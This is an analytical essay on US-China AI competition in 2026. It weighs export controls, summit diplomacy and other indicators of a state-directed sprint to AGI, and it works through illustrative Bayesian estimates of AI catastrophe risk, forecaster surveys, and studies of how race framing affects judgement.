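On 15 November, four days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced the rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. It took effect on the day of the meeting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced chips to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent company. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was drafting restrictions on Chinese AI while he was negotiating with China about AI safety.

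After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is a proposal, not an agreement.

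Bessent then made a larger claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Chinese account does not mention this either. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their official accounts.

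| Item | American account | Chinese account | Carried out by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Officials met once, before the September summit. Neither government appears to have announced another session. |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Bessent described it in November as still under construction. |
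| Military crisis communication | Work to go faster | A memorandum "as soon as possible" | The September text set no date. |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's description, without a definition | Absent | There is nothing specific to carry out. |
| Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent's description | Absent | Neither side has explained how it would work. |

Bessent's description of the channel comes from a speech that Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported on 11 November. Six days later, the promised talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had already pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would count, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"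 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The last row is based on Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), published on 28 November.

### What each step cost

The dialogue took a few officials' time on each side, and both sides gained from it. Technology leaders were pressing Trump for stricter rules, and the talks let him show some concern about safety without accepting those rules. Xi could appear as the equal partner of an American president on the most important technology of the day. A government planning a sprint would have agreed to the same talks, so they are cheap talk in the technical sense, although they may still do some good. Analysts cited by CBS News thought the September steps were important because working groups can keep disputes from escalating.

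The incident channel is also easy to set up, but a government that uses it to report a serious accident will reveal a weakness to its rival and perhaps embarrass a leading company at home. The first honest warning would therefore be much better evidence of good faith than the agreement was. In a discouraging precedent, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, even though the two militaries had a hotline.

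American companies will lose sales because of the chip rule. The rule also made it harder to export American technology to five countries, including some that the administration wanted as customers, and it risked spoiling a summit. Accepting these consequences is good evidence that Washington cares more about keeping its lead than about selling as many chips as possible. It is much weaker evidence of a sprint to AGI, because a government could want to keep a military and economic lead without expecting AGI soon, and because Washington kept licensing H200s. Whether such controls push China into a race is a separate question.

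Xi made a smaller sacrifice by receiving Trump warmly in the week of the new restrictions. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. If Beijing had believed that access to American chips over the next year would decide the future of the world, it would probably have retaliated or at least received Trump less warmly. But it also wanted lower tariffs and an extension of the trade truce due to end on 10 January 2027, which were sufficient reasons to welcome him warmly.

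No diplomatic step in 2026 placed inspectors in data centres, limited training runs or gave either government a way to verify the other's claims. The year's diplomacy is therefore very weak evidence that either government would accept a coordinated slowdown, and its vagueness is equally weak evidence that either is developing AI as fast as it can.

### How strongly the indicators count

In the table below, weak evidence is up to 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, and moderate evidence is 1.5 to 3 times as likely. These ratios are judgements, and none of the evidence seems strong enough for a ratio above 3.

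| Indicator | What observers have seen | Hypothesis it favours | Strength | What would reverse the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: computing power | State-funded data centres in many regions, with orders to use Chinese chips | Adoption | Moderate | Beijing assigns the best chips to one or two developers. |
| China: spending | Company plans a small fraction of American ones | Adoption | Weak, because chips are scarce | Spending runs far ahead of customer demand once chips are available. |
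| China: chip imports | Few H200 orders and a customs crackdown | Adoption | Moderate | State bodies buy or smuggle every advanced chip they can. |
| China: researchers | Some travel limits, but continued publication | Sprint | Weak | Officials lift the limits. |
| China: model release | Most leading models free to download | Adoption | Moderate | Beijing orders developers to keep their best models secret. |
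| China: safety rules | Binding rules for public services, with research exempt | Adoption | Weak | Leading developers get exemptions to save time. |
| China: armed forces | Thousands of AI contracts | Neither | None | Officers take part in directing frontier training runs. |
| US: computing power | Private companies in control of their own chips | Adoption | Moderate | Washington takes over or closely directs a leading developer. |
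| US: spending | $650 billion from four companies for 2026 | Neither, since companies are paying | None | Federal money pays for frontier training runs. |
| US: chip sales | Licences for H200 sales to China | Adoption | Moderate | Washington stops all sales of advanced chips to China. |
| US: overseas data centres | New limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips | Sprint | Weak | Washington relaxes the limits in exchange for trade concessions. |
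| US: researchers | No general limits on travel by American AI researchers | Adoption | Weak | Leading researchers need security clearances and permission to travel. |
| US: model release | Closed models, with access on sale | Adoption | Weak | Companies withhold their best models on government orders. |
| US: safety rules | Fewer federal rules, with some binding state laws | Sprint | Weak | Congress makes safety tests compulsory before release. |
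| US: armed forces | A strategy that ranks speed above perfect alignment | Sprint | Weak | The Pentagon delays useful systems until they pass safety tests. |
| Both: diplomacy | Talks and an unfinished incident channel | Neither | None | Either side admits inspectors or reports a serious accident of its own. |

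## Combining the evidence in one estimate

Two analysts can agree on every indicator and still disagree about the size of the risk. The following example shows how a sceptic and a hawk each get from their priors to an estimate of the total risk of AI catastrophe. All the inputs, including the likelihood ratios, are illustrative, and other estimators could defend different ones.

### Two analysts with the same evidence

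Both analysts are estimating the probability that the Chinese government is directing a sprint to AGI. The sceptic starts at 20%, a figure derived from the cases of the German bomb, the bomber gap and the missile gap. The hawk starts at 80%. The historical cases, correctly dated, support no more than about 60%, but someone who thinks it obvious that China is racing will start higher.

The two analysts agree that China's official texts are two-thirds as likely if there is a sprint as if there isn't, and that China's actions are half as likely. Founders' statements are mainly evidence about companies, but Beijing could run a sprint more easily with developers who already want AGI, so the analysts judge these statements one and a half times as likely if there is a sprint.

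| Evidence | Illustrative likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 20% | 80% |
| Official texts | 2/3 | 14% | 73% |
| Actions | 1/2 | 8% | 57% |
| Founders' statements | 3/2 | 11% | 67% |

The three ratios multiply to 1/2, so the evidence halves each analyst's odds. The sceptic's odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8, and the hawk's from 4:1 to 2:1. An analyst who started from the central historical figure of 37.5% would finish at 23%.

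The hawk's odds are still 16 times the sceptic's, as they were at the start, because shared evidence multiplies both by the same amount. Bringing the hawk down to the sceptic's original 20% would take three more independent bodies of evidence, each as strong as all the evidence so far.

### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. China's order that state-funded data centres use Chinese chips, its limits on H200 imports and its developers' release of free models each looked like moderate evidence against a sprint. An analyst who gave each a ratio of 1/2 and multiplied them would get 1/8. That ratio alone would cut the sceptic's estimate from 20% to 3% and the hawk's from 80% to 33%.

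But the order to use Chinese chips and the import limits probably come from the same decision to build a domestic chip industry. Anyone who knows about the order should hardly be surprised by the limits. The ratio for the second piece of evidence has to take the first as known:

P(import limits, given a sprint and the order) ÷ P(import limits, given no sprint and the order)

Suppose that once the order is in place, the probability of import limits is 75% with a sprint and 80% without one. The ratio for the limits is then about 0.94, and the combined ratio for the order and the limits is 0.47. The careless analyst would have used 0.25.

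Free models are more independent evidence, because companies chose to release them. The single ratio of 1/2 for all of China's actions is therefore cautious. With a ratio of 1/4, the sceptic would finish at 6% and the hawk at 50%.

Official texts and actions overlap too, since the five-year plan's call for self-reliance and the chip order are part of one policy. The prior can also already include evidence the analyst is about to add. Someone who settled on 80% after reading about Liang Wenfeng's ambitions for DeepSeek has already counted the founders' statements and shouldn't also apply the 3/2 for them.

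### From a sprint to a catastrophe

To calculate the total risk, the analysts need a probability for each of the three structures (a sprint by both states, competition mainly between companies, and a coordinated slowdown) and the risk of catastrophe under each. They hold the probability of a slowdown at 10% and assign company competition the probability that remains after subtracting the slowdown and the sprint.

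They also assume the United States is already sprinting, so China's choice alone decides whether both states sprint. The evidence from 2026 does not support this simplification. It also stretches "company competition" to include the case where only the United States sprints.

If *S* is the probability of a Chinese sprint, and the risks are 15% under a sprint, 8% under company competition and 3% under a slowdown, then

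total risk = *S* × 15% + (0.9 − *S*) × 8% + 0.1 × 3%

The sceptic's three terms are 1.7%, 6.3% and 0.3%, which add up to 8.3%. The hawk's are 10%, 1.9% and 0.3%, which add up to 12.2%. The next table repeats the calculation with two other sets of risks and adds the analyst who started at 37.5%.

| Illustrative risks (sprint, company competition, slowdown) | Sceptic | Central analyst | Hawk | Gap between hawk and sceptic |
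|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 8%, 3% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 3.9 points |
| 2%, 1%, 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| 50%, 5%, 3% | 9.8% | 15% | 35% | 25 points |

The gap follows a simple rule:

gap in total risk = gap in the probability of a sprint × (risk under a sprint − risk under company competition)

The geopolitical prior and the race framing both matter in proportion to how much more dangerous a sprint is than the alternatives. Before arguing over China, two people would benefit from checking whether they agree on that difference in danger.

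Views about the technology usually affect the total more than views about China do. In each of the first two rows, the hawk's total is about one and a half times the sceptic's, but each analyst's total is nearly eight times as large in the first row as in the second.

The assumption that the United States always sprints when China does widens the gap. If the chance is only 50%, the probability that both sprint is halved. With the first set of risks, the totals become 7.9% and 9.8%, and the gap shrinks from 3.9 percentage points to 1.9.

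### Which inputs move the total

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the answer moves. This one starts from the central analyst's 9.1%.

| Input | Illustrative range | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for a Chinese sprint | 20% to 80% | 8.3% to 12.2% |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 1/4 to 1 | 8.4% to 10.1% |
| Probability of a slowdown | 5% to 20% | 9.4% to 8.6% |
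| Risk under a sprint | 8% to 30% | 7.5% to 12.6% |
| Risk under company competition | 4% to 12% | 6.4% to 11.8% |

The order depends on how wide each range is, which is a matter of judgement. Still, the risk under company competition has a large effect because company competition is the most probable structure, and learning more about Beijing's intentions won't make that risk estimate more precise. An estimator with limited time might improve the result more by studying how careful the leading companies are than by reading another Chinese plan.

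### What forecasters have estimated

The best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran an existential-risk tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the median expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

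*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, while those of the sceptic and the hawk in the example differed by a factor of one and a half under the first set of risks. The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other.

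The past accuracy of the tournament's superforecasters and experts doesn't settle which group to trust. According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and the experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But someone can be right about the speed of AI and wrong about whether it will kill people or what governments will do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early forecast of how AI would develop, was mostly right about the technology but mostly wrong about politics and geopolitics. A good record on AI capabilities is therefore a poor reason to defer to someone's forecasts of what the Chinese government will do.

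The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions over three years. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for slow and rapid progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

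| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional on the speed of progress, not on a race between the United States and China. The panel answered questions about security and geopolitics in another wave, but did not condition these catastrophe forecasts on what the two governments do. Its definition of catastrophe is also narrower than the one in the worked example. It leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, and a war over AI might not count as a catastrophe that AI directly caused.

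An estimator can still use the panel's figures to work out part of the effect of a race. For illustration, if progress is either slow or rapid, and a sprint raises the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 60%, the risk by 2100 rises from 4.4% to 6.8%. This 2.4-point increase covers only the effect of speed, and secrecy or war would add to it. The calculation also assumes that rapid progress is equally dangerous whatever causes it. Forecasters who wrote down their reasons, including optimists, thought faster progress was riskier because society and policy would have less time to adapt, which would also apply to a sprint.

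The panel's early figure of 23% for rapid progress can't replace the invented 30%. It was a forecast, made in the survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, of how panellists would later vote on which scenario had come closest to the truth. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the votes to go to "rapid".

### Forecasts of a slowdown

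A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, recently estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay by a year or more AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Oscar published the result for Macroscopic Ventures, which had commissioned it, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (December 2026). The 19% includes companies slowing down voluntarily and the United States slowing down alone, so it is compatible with the example's 10% for a slowdown agreed between the two countries. Using 19% in the example, and taking the extra nine points from company competition, would lower the total risk by less than half a percentage point.

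The forecasters put the chance that a one-year delay would grow to two years at anywhere from 17% to 80%. Much of that spread came from disagreement about how quickly China would catch up if the United States paced itself, and about how likely the two countries were to reach a deal.

The probability of a slowdown could also change quickly. The Swift forecasters thought industry-wide government action was more likely after AI had caused a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Blocking one release is a much smaller step than a slowdown with China, but governments that had done it would find the next step easier.

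Oscar also warns against simply averaging the risk with pacing and the risk without it, weighted by the chance of each. Governments are more likely to act in worlds where AI is visibly dangerous, so the worlds without pacing are somewhat safer than average.

An invented example shows the size of the error. In it, AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Without pacing, the risk is 20% in the dangerous case and 2% in the safe one, and pacing halves both. Governments pace AI in 30% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones, so the true total risk is 9.45%. An estimator who ignores the connection between danger and pacing will take the average risks, 11% without pacing and 5.5% with it, weight them by the overall chances of no pacing and pacing, 80% and 20%, and get 9.9%.

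The multiplication is correct if the estimator uses the risk in the worlds where pacing would actually happen. That risk is 7.75%, compared with just under 9.9% in the worlds without pacing. This comparison makes pacing look only modestly helpful, although it halves the risk wherever governments try it.

Conditioning on a sprint can mislead in the opposite direction. Governments are most likely to sprint if AI is improving explosively, and such improvement would be dangerous even without a sprint. Some of the difference between 15% and 8% in the worked example may therefore be due to the explosive improvement rather than the sprint. If so, preventing a sprint would lower the risk by less than seven percentage points, although the total is still right if 15% and 8% are the true conditional risks.

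### No forecast of catastrophe conditional on a race

No published forecast appears to give separate probabilities of an AI catastrophe with and without a US-China race, so the 15% and 8% in the example are invented.

In the nearest survey question, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked how likely it was that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to direct military conflict between their armed forces "in the next decade or two". They surveyed 118 AI researchers and 396 registered American voters in October 2023 about this and 17 other dangers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) charts the answers but gives no percentage for this question in the text. Across all 18 dangers, the voters gave higher probabilities than the researchers and expected more harm.

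The question combines the chance of a race with the chance that a race leads to war, so even an exact percentage would not be a conditional estimate. Someone who answers 10% may think that a race is certain and has a 10% chance of ending in war, or that a race has a 20% chance of happening and a 50% chance of ending in war. The researchers were also a small, self-selected group, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people to find them.

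Work on how an AI race might lead to war hasn't filled the gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a path from a race through rising tension to war, but does not assign probabilities to the steps.

Surveys of foreign-policy experts cover the geopolitical side of the question. For the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, researchers asked more than 350 experts about the world in 2035. Of these, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI, and 54% expected dozens. 53% said a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate these abilities in fewer hands. That answer is conditional on conflict, but it concerns who holds the technology, not whether it causes a catastrophe. In an Atlantic Council poll of around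 450 experts, reported by Semafor, 70% predicted a conflict over Taiwan within ten years. The 70% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and the question wasn't about AI.

A forecasting panel could produce the missing estimate with fairly little effort. It would need a precise definition of a state-directed sprint, such as a government taking control of a leading developer's computing power, and would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe with and without one. CSET's *Future Indices* describes an earlier crowd-forecasting project that wrote scenarios around US-China tensions and tied them to events that people could forecast. Forecasters could do the same here with chip purchases, secrecy orders and takeovers of companies, and could then check at least the first part of the estimate against events.

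AI systems may be able to help. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. How well they handle conditional questions is still unresolved. Conditional forecasts are hard to check because they can be tested only if their conditions occur. If no government sprints, nobody will find out whether 15% was a good estimate of what a sprint would have done.

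### A low probability can still justify action

The right policy also depends on what a government would lose by preparing for a race that isn't happening, or by missing one that is. In the next table, "preparing" means steps such as better security at AI companies, closer monitoring of Chinese data centres and plans for a crisis. "Racing" means an American sprint. The losses are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

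| American policy | Loss if China is not sprinting | Loss if China is sprinting | Expected loss at 11% | Expected loss at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Prepare | 5 | 25 | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| Race | 30 | 10 | 27.8 | 16.7 |

Preparing for nothing costs 5, while being unprepared for a real sprint costs an extra 75. Preparation is therefore better than doing nothing whenever

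probability of a sprint > 5 ÷ (5 + 75) = 6.25%

The sceptic, who thinks there is an 11% chance that China is sprinting, should support a budget for preparation, and so should the hawk. They don't need to settle their disagreement about China first.

With these losses, racing beats preparation only if the probability of a sprint is above 62.5%, so the hawk would narrowly choose it and the sceptic would not. The table's figure of 10 for the loss from a mutual sprint may also be too low. If a mutual sprint is as dangerous as the opponents of racing argue, the loss may be higher than 25, and racing would then be the wrong choice at any probability.

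Officials often mix up the two kinds of reasoning by saying that it is safest to assume the worst. Suppose the sceptic's minister decides that the country must prepare, announces that China is racing, and has staff write 67% instead of 11% in their planning papers. Preparing was already the right decision at 11%. But staff who later use those papers to decide whether to race will find that racing has the lowest expected loss, although at 11% its expected loss is almost four times that of preparing. Using 67% would also raise the estimate of total risk from 8.3% to 12.2% without any new evidence.

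The loss estimates are only valid if American policy doesn't change what China does. If preparation frightened Beijing and raised the chance of a Chinese sprint from 11% to about 31%, preparing would be no better than doing nothing. Better security at AI companies is unlikely to frighten Beijing that much, but a publicly announced Manhattan Project for AGI might.

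## Checking whether the framing has biased the judgement or changed events

The sceptic and the hawk in the worked example updated correctly on the same evidence. Real estimators often receive evidence that has already been described as showing a race, sometimes by people with an agenda. That description may bias how they read the evidence. It may also change what governments do, raising the risk to match an estimate that was too high. Estimators have to check for each effect separately, because bias is an error to correct, while a change in government behaviour changes the risk itself.

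### Experiments on messages and labels

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether messages about an AI arms race change what Americans want their government to do. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. All the respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

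- A nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- A war-risk article said that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and their two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

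The articles changed very little, except that the war-risk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Even this result could be due to chance, because three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. Hawking's article also warned of war but did not have the same effect.

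For studying the race framing, the experiment's bigger limitation is that the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe could therefore compare the effects of different messages about a race, but not measure the effect of calling it a race.

Fear of AI doesn't necessarily make people want restraint. In the nine-country survey *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), people who thought AI was riskier were more likely to support military AI, contrary to what the researchers had expected. This may be because people who see AI as dangerous also worry about facing a rival that has it.

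A country's name can have a much larger effect when people judge a specific proposal. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked Americans whether the National Science Foundation should fund a research project with a foreign partner. They told respondents that the project had passed peer review, was unclassified and was not subject to export controls. They randomly varied whether the partner was in Germany or China.

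| Group | Partner | Fund | Fund with conditions | Don't fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,249 officials, think-tank staff and international relations scholars | Germany | 68.2% | 29.6% | 2.3% |
| The same group | China | 27.6% | 59.8% | 12.6% |
| 7,154 scientists | Germany | 47.5% | 50.9% | 1.9% |
| The same group | China | 29.7% | 65.8% | 4.5% |

The gap was similar among scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and those who had not, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation. The gap may not reflect bias, since someone could have good security reasons to ask more of a Chinese partner, and most people wanted to set conditions rather than refuse. Germany is also a close American ally, so the experiment doesn't show how China would compare with a neutral country. But the gap was nearly as large for environmental science as for robotics, whereas people weighing specific dangers would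 presumably have worried much more about robotics.

One informal pilot study came closer to testing how framing affects probability estimates, but it had only 42 participants, all from one online chat group. About half first read a scenario in which they were an American president whose advisers report that a Chinese AI is rapidly improving itself and will soon control China's armed forces. The advisers recommend an immediate military strike, which 38% of these readers authorised. All participants then estimated the chances of cooperation between the two countries over the next 100 years. Those who had read the scenario put the chance of mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres at 28%, compared with 23% among the others, and the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19%, compared with 13%.

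A simple test that combined all four questions gave a p-value of 0.04, but the same people answered every question, so the four results are not independent evidence. With about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could produce differences of this size. The scenario might also have affected people simply because it made them think hard about a crisis.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language about an AI race changes experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, researchers and voters all saw the same wording. They estimated the chance of an AI power imbalance that favoured authoritarianism, then judged how much impact "losing an AI race" might have. The sliders for probabilities started at zero, which may have pulled the answers down. Without comparison groups, nobody can say how much the wording or the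 sliders' starting point affected the answers.

### What polls find when leadership has a price

Surveys that ask only about American leadership in AI find strong support for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10 in spring 2025. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. Opinion may have been much the same in both surveys, with the 72% and 43% figures differing because they use different cutoffs for importance.

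Survey answers can change when the question presents AI leadership as a trade-off with safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, one majority wanted to keep the American lead and another preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, so some voters must hold both views. Opposing politicians can therefore both be accurate when one says that most Americans want to lead in AI and the other says that most would risk that lead for safety.

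The alternatives a poll offers also affect its result. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of likely voters chose a ban on local data centres over data centres with no AI rules. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%. A sponsor can therefore influence a result without falsifying anything. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include artists who feel threatened by AI, paid for the poll reported in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026).

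Many Americans are also mistaken about who is ahead. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although the best released American models were four to eight months ahead. Someone who supports a sprint because they think the United States is behind may change their mind if they learn it isn't. Concern about China may be harder to change. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were neither more nor less worried about Chinese leadership, and concluded that this worry came from broader views of China.

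There is less evidence about Chinese opinion. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* covered 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, and 60.7% of them thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Many future officials will come from these universities, but the students do not yet make policy.

### How leaders and analysts misread rivals

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence services judged a rival's intentions. Her cases were Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings with the rival's leaders, and interpreted them in line with what they already believed. Intelligence services relied on what they were organised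 to count, mainly weapons.

Personal impressions and counts of capabilities can both mislead people about a state's intentions. Neville Chamberlain trusted his own impression of Hitler too much. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev through their summits, and he judged Soviet aims more accurately than American analysts who still relied largely on the size of Soviet forces. Xi's airport welcome for Trump in November 2026 was the kind of vivid evidence that leaders overvalue. An estimator who works mainly from chip counts and test scores relies on capabilities, as intelligence services do, and may overlook intentions.

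Robert Jervis described several other errors in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and deliberate than it is. When Chinese local governments build data centres that stand idle, an American may see part of a national AI plan. When Washington licenses some chips and restricts others, a Chinese analyst may see a trap, although different officials may have won different arguments. Governments also assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. An American official who regards export controls as defensive will then treat Chinese retaliation as proof of aggression, and a Chinese official can make the same mistake about American retaliation.

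Stereotypes can take the place of missing evidence. Kerry McInerney argued in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American talk of an AI arms race revives old racist fears of China as technologically powerful and morally alien. An estimator influenced by such fears might assume that Chinese developers care little about safety instead of checking what they do. McInerney's reading of the rhetoric can't measure how much these fears change anyone's estimate. In the experiment by Furnas and colleagues, the gap between German and Chinese partners persisted even among Asian scientists, which suggests that ethnic prejudice is not the whole explanation. Criticism of Beijing is not racist in itself. Claims about Chinese laws or institutions can be checked, unlike most claims about how "the Chinese" think.

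### People who gain from the race story

Threat inflation, which means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports, can be profitable. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced how technology companies used the race with China to get the policies they wanted. Liu's article for Transformer, based on the paper, includes two examples. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate, which was questioning him about a privacy scandal, that limits on facial recognition could leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors.

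In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses the country to argue for policies as different as faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes how China also served as an example of the kind of regulation to avoid in Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024.

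People who agree that there is a race still draw different conclusions from it, and its existence doesn't settle which of them is right. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, wanted to keep controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Both have a commercial interest in the question, since AMD sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want to buy them.

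Critics of the race story have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND. Liu's article names both among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Chinese state media benefit when Americans exaggerate. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) reported that Fox News had apologised on air after a guest alleged that Chinese money was funding opponents of data centres in Utah. The newspaper had a strong motive to publicise this, but that hardly matters because anyone can check whether Fox apologised.

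Motives matter much more for claims that outsiders cannot check. Suppose an estimator thinks there is a 30% chance that China is sprinting. A neutral expert would say "China is sprinting" 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. Hearing this from the expert would raise the estimate to 63%, because the likelihood ratio is 4. A defence contractor would say it 95% of the time if it were true and 85% if it were false, so hearing it from the contractor would raise the estimate only to 32%.

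The contractor's statement that China was sprinting is nearly worthless as evidence, but it isn't a reason to lower the estimate below 30%. Having a motive to make a claim isn't evidence that the claim is false. The physicist Edward Teller badly wanted to build a hydrogen bomb and warned that the Soviet Union might build one first, and the Soviet Union did have a hydrogen bomb programme.

### How belief could create a race

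Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of an actual race. Even if nobody is racing, the talk can make safety rules look too burdensome and cooperation look naive. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected some real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's announcement that it wanted global leadership in AI.

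Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, writing that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The story could still be true even if it came mainly from Americans. His warning that the story might become a self-fulfilling prophecy is more important for an estimate of risk.

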